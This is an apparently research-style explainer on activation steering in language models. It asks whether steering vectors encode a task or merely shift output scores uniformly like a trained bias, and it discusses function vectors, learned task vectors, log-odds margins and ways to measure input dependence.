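# Does a steering effect depend on the input? Constant and input-conditional effects as a test of task encoding in language models

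## What does it mean for a steering effect to depend on the input?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. An experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes the prompt. With a suitable vector, a model given only "hot →" can answer "cold", and it can give opposites for many other words, although the prompt contains no request for opposites.

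Success of this kind has two possible explanations. The vector may supply a representation of the task "give the opposite", which the model then applies to the query word. Or the vector may raise the scores of certain output words by about the same amount on every prompt, as training a bias term would, and the right answers may happen to be among those words. Varying the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. Unlike a uniform shift, a vector that carries the task should have less effect when the prompt already specifies that task, and should produce different answers for different query words.

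### From a prompt to a set of scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the kind of model at issue here, turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update as

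h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σ a(ℓ, j),

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP, and the sum runs over the outputs of the attention heads j in that layer. Because layers communicate by addition, anything written into the stream stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. That holds for a vector an experimenter writes as much as for one the model writes.

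After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix W, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(k)).

The softmax denominator is the same for every candidate answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them: log p(cold) − log p(hot) = z(cold) − z(hot). This difference is the log-odds margin of "cold" over "hot". Adding a fixed amount to the logit of "cold" changes the margin by that amount, whatever its starting value. The same addition changes the probability of "cold" a lot when that probability is near one half, but very little when it is near 0 or 1.

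### The edit and the sources of the vector

To steer a model, the experimenter picks a layer and one or more token positions, then replaces the residual stream h there with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a strength that can be positive or negative.

Methods differ in how they obtain v. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes difference-in-means as the most widely used technique. It runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists related methods, including Activation Addition, which contrasts pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages such differences over many examples.

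The claim that a vector can carry a whole task comes from work on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that early layers compress the examples into a vector θ that does not depend on the query x, and that later layers apply the rule specified by θ to x without going back to the examples.

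To test the split, they had to keep the query out of θ and the demonstrations out of the later computation. They gave the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, and copied the residual stream at the final arrow after a chosen layer. Then they ran the model on a new query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and replaced the state at the arrow with the copied vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same short prompt without the copied vector reached only 10 to 20%. For antonyms in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 19% with the short prompt alone, 74% with the copied vector and 80% with the demonstrations.

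Because the vector comes from a prompt with a dummy query about a different word, it cannot contain the answer to the new query, so the model must still get that answer from the new query itself. The vector may not specify how to do this, however. The query alone may already favour the right word, and the vector may only suppress competing words. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Steering usually adds to the residual stream, but their procedure replaces it, which discards whatever the model had computed at the arrow by that layer.

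Todd and colleagues independently arrived at a similar vector, and they did add it. They first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, made the model produce antonyms with 24.3% accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. To find a stronger vector, they measured how much each attention head contributed. They shuffled the outputs in the demonstrations ("hot → small, big → cold") so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule, then replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts. They measured the head's contribution by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. For GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

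Adding function vectors about a third of the way through GPT-J's layers raised average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, from 5.5% to 57.5% on queries without demonstrations and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector triggers the model's own procedure for a task rather than carrying out the task itself.

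Gradient descent is a more direct way to find a vector. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model's weights, inserts a vector into its hidden states, and adjusts that vector to minimise −log p(y | x, θ), which falls as the model gives the correct answer y a higher probability. The paper calls the result a learned task vector. It performs well enough that the paper also compares it with established fine-tuning methods. The training objective rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so the name alone is no reason to believe that the vector represents a task.

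### Two accounts of a successful edit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish two ways an edit may produce the same output. It may write a task state that the model then uses, or it may bias later computation towards that output. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) makes the related point that vectors taken from demonstrations can induce the demonstrated behaviour without capturing the full mechanism of in-context learning.

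Under the *task encoding* account, the vector puts the model into an internal state that specifies which task to perform, and later layers apply that task to the input. Shih and colleagues set a demanding condition for such claims, which is that a later computation must use the edited value as its supposed meaning requires. For antonyms, this would mean that the same edit yields "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall".

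The rival account is *bias-like fine-tuning*. A bias is a trainable constant that a layer adds to its output on every input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a steering vector is mathematically the same as changing a bias. Where a layer computes Wh + b, steering turns b into b + mΔb, so the activation changes by mΔb on every input. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank update BA to the weight matrix, changes the activation by m·BAh, which varies with h. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors directly as biases, one per layer, with all other parameters frozen, and relates this to BitFit, an earlier method that tunes only a model's bias terms.

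Steering is only partly comparable to fine-tuning. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a trained steering vector and a BitFit bias inside the same layer receive different gradients, so training may not lead them to the same solution. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, because fine-tuning a layer changes only the layer's output, while steering shifts both that output and the residual stream it is added to. "Bias-like" therefore refers only to training a constant offset, not to fine-tuning in general.

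### A constant intervention need not have a constant effect

Xu and colleagues' equivalence holds for every steering vector, including one that encodes a task perfectly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise calls a contrastive steering vector "a constant bias offset", which correctly describes the edit but does not establish how the edit affects the output.

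A constant intervention adds the same αv on every input. That is a fact about the procedure, known before anyone runs the model. A constant effect is a change in the output scores that is the same on every input, and only measurement can establish it. If F stands for everything the model does between the edited layer and the logits, the effect on input x is

Δz(x) = F(h(x) + αv) − F(h(x)).

When F is linear, the effect of an edit does not depend on the input. For example, an edit after the last layer changes the logits by αWv on every prompt, leaving aside the final normalisation step. Elhage and colleagues observe that in simplified transformers with attention layers and no MLPs, biases mostly multiply out to biases on the logits. In a full model, the effect can depend on the input because the MLPs are nonlinear and the attention patterns can shift in response to the edit. The same addition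 may therefore have a large effect on one prompt and very little on another.

Antonyms are a useful example because the task is its own inverse. Todd and colleagues point out that no fixed offset between word embeddings could implement it. The same offset would have to take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", so adding it twice would have to lead back to the starting embedding, which only a zero vector does. A similar argument applies to the output scores. A constant effect changes the margin of "cold" over "hot" by the same amount on "hot →" and "cold →", but "cold" should win on the first prompt and "hot" on the second. The shift therefore helps one prompt and hurts the other, or leaves the margin unchanged. Both answers can still be correct if the model's existing preferences are strong enough, so accuracy alone does not reveal whether an effect is constant.

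An effect that varies between inputs also need not come from a task. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, on the model Gemma-3-4B-PT. The vector favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, whether or not it was correct. Its effect therefore depended heavily on the input, even though the intervention was constant.

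### What each account predicts

Four kinds of prompt distinguish the accounts. The table gives each account's predictions for an antonym vector at a fixed strength, where a "gain" is a rise in the log-odds margin over a named alternative.

| Prompt | Example | Task encoding | Bias-like fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare query | hot → | "Cold" gains here, and "short" gains after "tall →" | A fixed set of words gains, whatever the query |
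| Task already specified | big → small, fast → slow, hot → | "Cold" gains little more | "Cold" gains as much as on the bare query |
| Content-free input | N/A → | No particular gain for "cold" | "Cold" gains as much as on the bare query |
| Conflicting task | big → grande, fast → rápido, hot → | The opposite of the query word gains on its Spanish translation | "Cold" gains on "caliente" as much as on the bare query |

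Steering is usually shown on the bare query, but a single query word hardly separates the two accounts, since both allow "cold" to become more likely. The bare query is also not entirely neutral. In Hendel and colleagues' results, the seven models gave the expected antonym for 19 to 43% of words with no demonstrations in the prompt and no vector, so the arrow format alone seems to suggest the task some of the time.

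Prompts that already specify the task are more informative, but the prediction that the steering effect will fade on them assumes that later layers respond mainly to whether the task state is present. Demonstrations of antonyms should already have put the model into that state, so under this assumption adding it again should have little effect. If later layers instead respond in proportion to the state's size, adding it again could further strengthen the answer, and a real task encoding would then look like a bias.

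A content-free input such as "N/A" contains no word to find the opposite of. A vector that encodes the task may still make a one-word reply more likely, but it should not favor "cold". If the vector makes "cold" more likely by the same amount after "N/A" as after "hot →", the increase does not depend on the query.

On the conflicting prompt, a change of answer from "caliente" to "cold" is only weak evidence of task encoding, because a large enough uniform shift also produces it. The prompt "tall →" is a better test, since task encoding predicts "short" while a uniform shift still favors "cold". It also matters whether the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream or, like Hendel and colleagues, overwrites the residual stream with it. Overwriting removes the Spanish task from that position, but if the vector is added, the Spanish task remains and competes with the new one.

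This way of testing a vector has no standard protocol, but its parts come from several lines of work. Hendel and colleagues inject one task's vector into prompts that demonstrate another, Todd and colleagues compare queries given alone with prompts whose demonstrations follow no consistent rule, and Shih and colleagues check whether an edited state leads to different outputs under different later operations. The usual standard of success is looser. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a task vector successfully formed when performance with it is close to that of in-context learning and better than performance without demonstrations. That criterion measures only performance, so a vector with a constant effect could meet it on any set of queries where the shift favours enough of the right answers.

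## How can a uniform shift produce correct answers?

A model can rank the right label above the wrong one and still answer with neither, because an unrelated word scores higher than both. In an invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens: "positive", "negative" and "the". An experimenter gives the model two film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:", and adds 4 to the logits of both labels on every input.

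| Review | Logits before (positive, negative, "the") | Answer before | Logits after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2, 1, 5 | "the" | 6, 5, 5 | "positive" |
| Unfavourable | 1, 2, 5 | "the" | 5, 6, 5 | "negative" |

Accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, although the shift is the same for both reviews and contains no information about either. The log-odds margin of "positive" over "negative" stays at +1 for the favourable review and −1 for the unfavourable one. The model had already separated the reviews before the shift and lacked only the label set.

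Gradient descent would readily find such a shift. In the example, it raises the probability of the correct label from 4.7% to 57.6%, so the usual training loss, −log p(correct), falls from 3.07 to 0.55. Larger equal shifts lower the loss towards 0.31 but not below it. By then "the" has almost no probability, and the remaining loss arises because the correct label is only modestly more probable than the other label. An equal shift cannot change the ratio between their probabilities.

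The same arithmetic limits accuracy. If a third review is unfavourable but has the logits (2, 1, 5), adding the same amount to both labels will never make the model answer "negative". An equal shift therefore cannot raise accuracy above what the unsteered model achieves when we compare only its label scores. If a steered model exceeds that accuracy, the vector has done more than promote the labels equally.

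A constant shift can exceed this ceiling if it differs between labels. Zhao and colleagues used such shifts in a 2021 method called contextual calibration. The method replaces the review with a content-free input such as "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides the label probabilities on real inputs by these values. Dividing a probability by a fixed number subtracts a fixed amount from its logarithm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "positive" 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 after "N/A". Calibration then moves the margin by log 4, or about 1.39, towards "negative" on every review. A review with original probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative" is now labelled negative. If the model leans towards "positive" whatever the text, this shift corrects some of its errors without changing how it processes any review.

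A uniform shift can also produce correct answers when it promotes many words. After "France", a model may rank "Paris" above every other capital but below a comma or a line break. Raising the scores of all capitals by the same amount would then produce the right answer for France, and for any other country whose capital the model already ranks above the others.

### What learned task vectors gain

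Yang and colleagues train their learned task vectors only to make correct answers more probable, so the training does not penalise a vector that merely promotes the label words. In the basic set-up, they inject the vector θ at one layer and only at the last token, so they train exactly d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream.

The baseline score, with no demonstrations and no vector, suggests that a vector could raise accuracy a lot just by promoting the labels. The experiments cover seven tasks. Three have a different answer for each query: naming capitals, capitalising first letters and giving antonyms. The other four are classification tasks with fixed labels: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews, two labels), TREC (question types, six labels), and SNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another, three and two labels). Averaged over the seven tasks, Llama3-70B scores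 2.5% at baseline, 78.2% with a learned vector at its middle layer, and 81.9% with eight demonstrations.

Without steering, Llama3-70B averages 2.5%, far below the roughly 21% it would get by picking at random among the valid labels of the four classification tasks and failing every item of the other three. It must therefore usually answer the classification queries with something that is not a label. Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B also start below 21%, at 12.5% and 14.8%. A vector that only brings the labels to the top could thus produce some of the improvement, though these averages cannot show how much. A baseline that compared only the unsteered model's label scores would measure how much for the classification tasks.

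Yang and colleagues also compare a learned vector with two established fine-tuning methods on SST-2, using Llama3.1-8B and editing only its first layer.

| Method | Trained parameters | SST-2 accuracy | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned task vector | d | 92.89% | A fixed vector at a fixed strength |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2d | 91.63% | A fixed direction, at a strength that depends on the input |
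| Prefix tuning, length 2 | d | 85.67% | A pull towards fixed vectors, at a strength that depends on the input |

The last column follows from how each method works. At rank 1, LoRA's update reduces to b(a·h), where a and b are trained vectors, so the input affects only the strength of the edit and not its direction. Prefix tuning places trained keys and values in front of the prompt, so that attention heads can draw on them as if they were tokens. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to one. If o(x) is the output without the prefix, the output with it is

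o′(x) = (1 − λ(x)) o(x) + λ(x) v,

where v is the trained value and λ(x) is the share of attention that the prefix attracts. With two prefix positions, v is a weighted mixture of two trained values. The real tokens keep their weights relative to one another, so the prefix cannot redirect the head from one word of the review to another. Petrov and colleagues have made this argument in general form: prefix tuning only biases the outputs of attention.

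On SST-2, the edit that is the same for every input does best, although it leads LoRA by only 1.26 percentage points on a single dataset. High accuracy on this task evidently does not require an edit that varies with the review, though the edit's effect could still vary between reviews.

### One linear map from the vector to the output

To find out what the later layers do with the vector, Yang and colleagues tested whether a single matrix could predict its effect on SST-2. They recorded the last-token state at the final layer for many reviews, with and without the vector, and fitted a matrix W so that

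h′(final) − h(final) ≈ Wθ.

The right-hand side does not include the review, so a perfect fit would mean that the vector changes the final state by the same amount for every review. During fitting, the researchers added random noise half the length of θ to θ, because a fit to a single fixed vector has a degenerate solution that only reproduces that vector.

Yang and colleagues then used W to build a substitute for θ. Let u(pos) and u(neg) be the rows of the unembedding matrix for "positive" and "negative". Under the fitted map, injecting a vector v changes the two label logits by u(pos)·Wv and u(neg)·Wv. For a given length, the vector that most increases the sum of these changes points along Wᵀ(u(pos) + u(neg)). They scaled this proxy vector to the length of θ and injected it at the same layer. At most layers, it matched the accuracy of the trained vector. Results were similar in the other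 models they tested, except at certain layers.

This is the experiment closest to adding 4 to both labels. The method for constructing the proxy treats the labels alike and uses nothing that would help distinguish good reviews from bad ones, yet injecting the proxy gives about the same accuracy as training.

Trained vectors that are added at a late layer already point towards the label directions. The logit lens multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it would promote if it reached the output unchanged. For a vector trained at layer 24 of Llama3-8B, the top ten tokens are all variants of "positive" and "negative", while a vector trained at layer 8 gives unrelated fragments such as "tring" and "erk". Yang and colleagues split W into a rotation and a stretch, and found that the rotation alone turns early vectors towards the label directions. Once rotated, the early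 vectors also decode to task-related tokens. Late vectors need little rotation. In Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, however, vectors from both depths decode to mostly irrelevant tokens.

Part of θ's path through the network is also nearly constant by construction. When θ is injected at the last position, each later attention head adds c·W(O)W(V)θ to the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. Here W(V) and W(O) are the head's value and output matrices, and c is the last token's attention weight on itself. Only c depends on the input. Yang and colleagues summed W(O)W(V)θ over all later heads, without c, and injected the result in place of θ. This restored much of the gain in Llama3.1-8B and worked in four of seven other models, but failed in the other three.

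This does not prove that the effect on the output is constant. An effect can be linear in the vector θ and still differ between reviews. For example, it might equal A(x)θ, where the matrix A(x) depends on the review x. Fitting one W to all reviews averages over these matrices, so the proxy's success shows only that the average is good enough for accuracy on SST-2. The paper's check on its linear account is also fairly weak. Across the 32 layers of Llama3.1-8B, the predicted mismatch in label logits between the proxy and the trained vector has a correlation of −0.49 with the proxy's accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

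Another of the paper's measurements may count against a purely equal shift. Yang and colleagues tracked the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect labels, along with two other measures, and report that early vectors improve all three gradually over several layers. Adding the same amount to both labels leaves the gap unchanged on every review. Favouring one label by a constant amount widens the gap on half of a balanced set and narrows it equally on the other half, so the average stays the same. If the average gap widens on such a set, the vector's effect must depend on the review.

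### Transfer between tasks that share labels

If a learned vector works mainly by promoting label words, it should help on other tasks that use the same words and do nothing elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI and applied it to their other six tasks. It scored 46.21% on RTE, 1.30% on capitals, 0.67% on capitalisation and 0.00% on SST-2, TREC and antonyms. The capitals task shares no answers with the others, and a vector trained on it scored 9.39% on RTE and at most 5.06% on the rest. They conclude that the degree of overlap between label sets fundamentally limits how well a task vector generalises.

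RTE has two labels, "true" and "false", so random guessing would score about 50%, and the RTE figure of 46.21% is below chance. The paper describes SNLI and RTE as sharing a binary label set, but its SNLI prompts use three labels, "true", "maybe" and "false". A vector that promoted all three would sometimes produce "maybe", which is never correct on RTE, and random choice among the three would score about 33%. The result shows that the model now often answers with a valid label, since the 46% of answers that are correct must be "true" or "false". It is not evidence that the vector helps the model judge whether one sentence follows from another.

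SNLI and RTE also have more in common than overlapping labels. Both test inference between sentences, and the paper's prompts for them are almost identical, with both listing the possible answers. A vector that encoded the inference task might therefore also transfer between them, and should then score well above chance. To isolate the effect of the labels, one would have to apply the SNLI vector to an unrelated task with the same answers, such as true-or-false questions about geography.

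The vectors' directions are similarly ambiguous. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task and found that vectors for the same task resemble one another. Vectors for different tasks mostly do not, although the SNLI and RTE vectors are moderately similar. They also added a vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum gave higher accuracy on the combined task ("actor" to "actrice") than demonstrations did. The vectors may encode two operations that the model can chain. Or one may promote French words and the other may promote feminine words, so that French feminine words gain most from the sum.

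### How close is steering to training a bias?

The comparison with bias training is exact for some biases and loose for others. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* shows the difference by comparing gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after a layer. A steering vector w added there with strength α has gradient αg. BitFit instead trains a bias b inside the layer, where y = Wh + b and the layer adds f(y) to the stream. By the chain rule, the gradient for b is Jᵀg, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at y.

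The paper's formula for the bias also includes a factor Wᵀ, which does not seem to follow from the paper's definitions, because b is added after the multiplication by W. Without that factor, the two gradients agree up to α when f is the identity, as when the layer adds its bias directly to the stream, because J is then the identity matrix. If f is nonlinear, J changes with the input, so the bias moves the residual stream by different amounts for different inputs. An ordinary trained bias may therefore have a less uniform effect on the stream than a steering vector.

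*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares steering with training the weight matrices. For small changes, altering an MLP's input matrix by ΔW shifts its intermediate values by ΔWh, while steering its input by Δh shifts them by WΔh. Steering must make these shifts equal to imitate fine-tuning, and since ΔWh depends on h, the steering vector must in general vary with the input. The paper defines the ideal steering edit as the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix adds another input-dependent term, which steering before the MLP cannot reproduce, so the paper moves its edit to the end of the block. The equivalence is first-order and may fail for large changes.

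The main method in that work adds W₂φ(W₁h) to the stream, which varies with the input, but the experiments also test a version with one constant vector per layer. Across four models and six benchmarks, these constant vectors average 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, they score 86.6%, against 86.4% for fine-tuning. The largest shortfall is with Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a long-context benchmark, where constant vectors score 65.3%, the input-dependent edit 74.0%, and full fine-tuning 77.1%. Constant edits therefore recover much of the benefit of fine-tuning, although on some tasks an input-dependent edit recovers more. These scores do not measure how uniform the effects on the output are.

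### A first word that improves mathematics

Adding a vector at the last layer changes the logits in the same way for every input, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the model's weights and trained a separate vector for each layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% when sampling without a vector, 29.4% with only the last-layer vector, and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. A practically uniform shift therefore produced about half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

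Under the logit lens, this vector most strongly promotes the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. When Sinii and colleagues measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 problems, "To" again increased most, mainly at the first word of the answer. The vector is added at every position, but "To" is rarely a likely next token in the middle of a solution, so the same increase in its logit has little effect there.

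They then removed the vector and placed "To" at the start of the answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. An answer that opens with "To" presumably tends to continue as a worked solution, and the unmodified model does all the mathematics. A shift that contains no information about the problem can therefore change all the text that follows, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next.

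The pattern is weaker in Llama3.1-8B-It. The last-layer vector closes only a modest part of the gap to full training, and no token aligns with it at more than 0.12, though the highest-scoring tokens are variants of "Step" and "final". Starting the answer with "Step" still helps, and it works better than the vector when the model always picks its most probable token, plausibly because the vector keeps disturbing later words after the first one has had its effect.

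A vector added one layer earlier also passes through the last layer's attention and MLP. Sinii and colleagues add their vectors at every token position, and attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends as before passes on the same transformed vector whatever the prompt. The vector's effect through the final MLP, however, can vary with the input. In Qwen the vector at this layer reached 36.9%, and much of its effect ran through that MLP. It still promoted "To", but in one case it also favoured "calculations" over "solution". Last-layer vectors also differ from those at all other layers. Their average effect on the final hidden state has a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the effects of vectors from other layers, while those effects have a similarity of 0.75 or more with one another. The finding about first words therefore does not carry over to steering in the middle of the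 network.

### Is choosing the labels part of the task?

A defender of task vectors can reply that selecting a label set is part of specifying a task. The instruction "answer positive or negative" does little more than name the labels, but most people would agree that it tells the model something about what to do. Demonstrations also help select the labels. Yang and colleagues found that in a prompt with demonstrations, the state at the last token begins to align with the label words at around layers 18 to 20 of 32. The effect of their injected vectors switches from delayed to immediate at about the same depth. A vector that only promotes the labels would therefore reproduce one component of in-context learning.

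The reply is sound but incomplete, because a label set does not specify how inputs map to labels. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example wants the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews count as "negative" and unfavourable ones as "positive". The label set is the same, but adding 4 to both labels now gives 0% accuracy. No constant shift can produce the swapped labels, because it would have to lower the margin of "positive" over "negative" by more than 1 on the favourable review and raise it by more than 1 on the unfavourable one.

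Promoting the label words produces correct answers on the usual sentiment task only because the model already matches inputs to those labels by default. This default matching appears to be good enough on SST-2, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that the vector encodes the task. Tasks that share labels but require different answers to the same input would be a stricter test of the vector, because promoting the label words would not be enough to determine the right answer.

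## How should input dependence be measured?

Because accuracy does not reveal whether a vector's effect is constant, one has to measure the change in the scores on each input, on a scale where equal shifts look equal. The log-odds margin is such a scale. Let m(x) be the margin of a target answer over a named alternative on input x, and let m′(x) be the same margin after steering. The per-input effect is

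δ(x) = m′(x) − m(x).

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) use this margin in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* to measure how strongly a model tends towards a behaviour. They note that the target's probability, normalised over the two answers, ranks inputs in the same order. They prefer the margin because it involves no softmax and so probably responds more linearly to changes in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes δ for each sample and also counts the inputs that move in the wrong direction, which an average hides.

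### Choosing the two answers

The value of δ depends on which alternative the correct label is compared with. In the invented film-review example, the equal shift raises the margin of the correct label over "the" by 4 on both reviews but leaves the margin between the two labels unchanged.

Xu and colleagues measure these two changes separately. Their preference log-odds is the margin between two opposed answers, and their utility log-odds compares the combined probability of both answers with the probability of everything else. In the film-review example, preference stays the same and utility rises from −2.69 to 1.31 on both reviews, as expected when steering promotes a label set. The utility measure suits short labels best. If the two answers are whole sentences, it covers only those two exact texts, and a model can write a good review that matches neither.

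The measured effect also depends on whether the target changes with the input. Suppose that an antonym vector raises the margin of the correct answer by 2 on both "hot →" and "cold →". δ is the same on both prompts, but the vector favours "cold" over "hot" on the first and "hot" over "cold" on the second. If we measure the margin of "cold" over "hot" on both prompts, δ is +2 on the first and −2 on the second. A test for a constant effect therefore needs to compare the same two words on every input. The correct answer can be used as the target when the query stays the same and only the rest of the prompt changes.

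### The interaction with the prompt

The redundancy test does exactly that. It compares prompts that leave the task open, such as "hot →", with prompts that specify it through demonstrations or an instruction. The interaction is

I = mean δ(open) − mean δ(specified).

Suppose steering raises the margin of "cold" over "hot" from −2 to 0 on the bare query, and from 4 to 4.5 after demonstrations of antonyms. Then δ is 2 on the bare query and 0.5 after the demonstrations, and I is 1.5.

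A positive interaction means steering has a smaller effect when the prompt already specifies the task. Task encoding predicts this if later layers respond mainly to whether the task state is present. A negative interaction means steering has a larger effect on prompts that specify the task, perhaps because the vector strengthens a procedure that only the demonstrations trigger. When the interaction is zero, the effects of the vector and the prompt on the margin add up.

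A bias-like vector would give an interaction of zero, but so might a vector that carries a concept. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's answers as expressing a belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior odds. With N examples and steering strength α, they write the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept as

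aα + b + γN^κ,

where a, b, γ and κ are fitted numbers. The steering term aα does not involve N, so the interaction is zero however many examples the prompt contains. The fitting answer in their persona data is "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a uniform shift towards "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other. Their equation thus describes a vector with a constant effect on belief in the concept, but not on the score of any one word.

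### Saturation

Measuring in probabilities can make a uniform shift look like redundancy. The table shows this for a vector that adds exactly 2 to the margin on three prompts, each with only two possible answers.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

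If the first row is a bare query and the last row is the same query after demonstrations, the vector's effect, measured in probability, seems to shrink by about 96% when the prompt specifies the task. Its effect on the log-odds is the same in both rows. For small shifts, the rise in probability is about p(1 − p) times the shift in the margin, and that factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.018 at 0.982.

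Rounding creates a related problem. The last probability in the table is 0.9975, and converting the rounded value 0.998 back into log-odds gives 6.2 instead of 6. Estimating probabilities by counting sampled answers is even less precise, since a few dozen samples can hardly distinguish 0.982 from 0.998. Computing δ from the logits is safer.

Saturation also limits what a good fit to probabilities can show. For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation of Bigelow and colleagues predicted average probabilities at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. After many examples, however, the fitting answer was close to its ceiling at every strength, so probabilities there barely constrain the interaction. Their predictions of where the fitting answer overtakes its rival, which correlated at 0.97 with the observed crossing points, are more informative because probability is most sensitive to the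 margin when it is near one half. Both results concern averages, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than the raw data. The equation could hold for averages even if δ varied a lot between questions.

### Splitting the effect into parts

To describe that variation, group the inputs by the answer the task requires, keep the pair of words fixed, and split δ into three parts. Variance alone will not do, because a constant shift contributes nothing to it. The mean of δ² does include the constant shift:

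mean δ² = (mean δ)² + variance between groups + variance within groups.

Suppose steering changes the margin of "positive" over "negative" by 3 and 2 on two favourable reviews, and by 0 and −1 on two unfavourable ones. The overall mean is 1, so the constant part is 1² = 1. The group means are 2.5 and −0.5, each 1.5 from the overall mean, so the task-content part is 1.5² = 2.25. Each review is 0.5 from its group mean, so the remainder is 0.5² = 0.25. The three parts add up to 3.5, the mean of the squared changes (9, 4, 0 and 1). If steering changed every margin by the same amount, the task-content part and the remainder would both be zero.

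The direction of the group difference matters as well as its size, because a vector that pushed every review towards the wrong label could produce the same 2.25. Even a difference in the right direction may have a simpler explanation than sensitivity to task content. The vector in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* favoured whichever answer the model already scored higher. Since models usually score the right label higher on easy reviews, a vector like this would look sensitive to task content. Reviews that the unsteered model gets wrong can distinguish these explanations, because a vector that only amplifies the model's existing answer would push those reviews towards the wrong label.

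The variance left over after grouping inputs mostly reflects real differences between them rather than noise, because a model's logits for a fixed prompt are essentially deterministic. When Tan and colleagues split the variance of steering effects by answer format, such as whether "A" or "B" stood for the target behaviour, a large part remained unexplained in many datasets.

### The theory of steering strength

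*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies how a constant shift in the logits changes probabilities as the strength grows. It uses a simplified model with no layers, which gives each context a freely trained vector h and computes the logits as Wh. The vocabulary is divided into concepts, which are non-overlapping sets of tokens of equal size, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after any other, and nothing else about the context affects its probability. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The steering vector v is the difference between the mean h for contexts of the target concept and the mean h for other contexts.

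Steering then gives the logits W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv. The shift αWv is constant across contexts, so the model cannot represent a vector whose effect depends on the input, such as one that promotes "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall".

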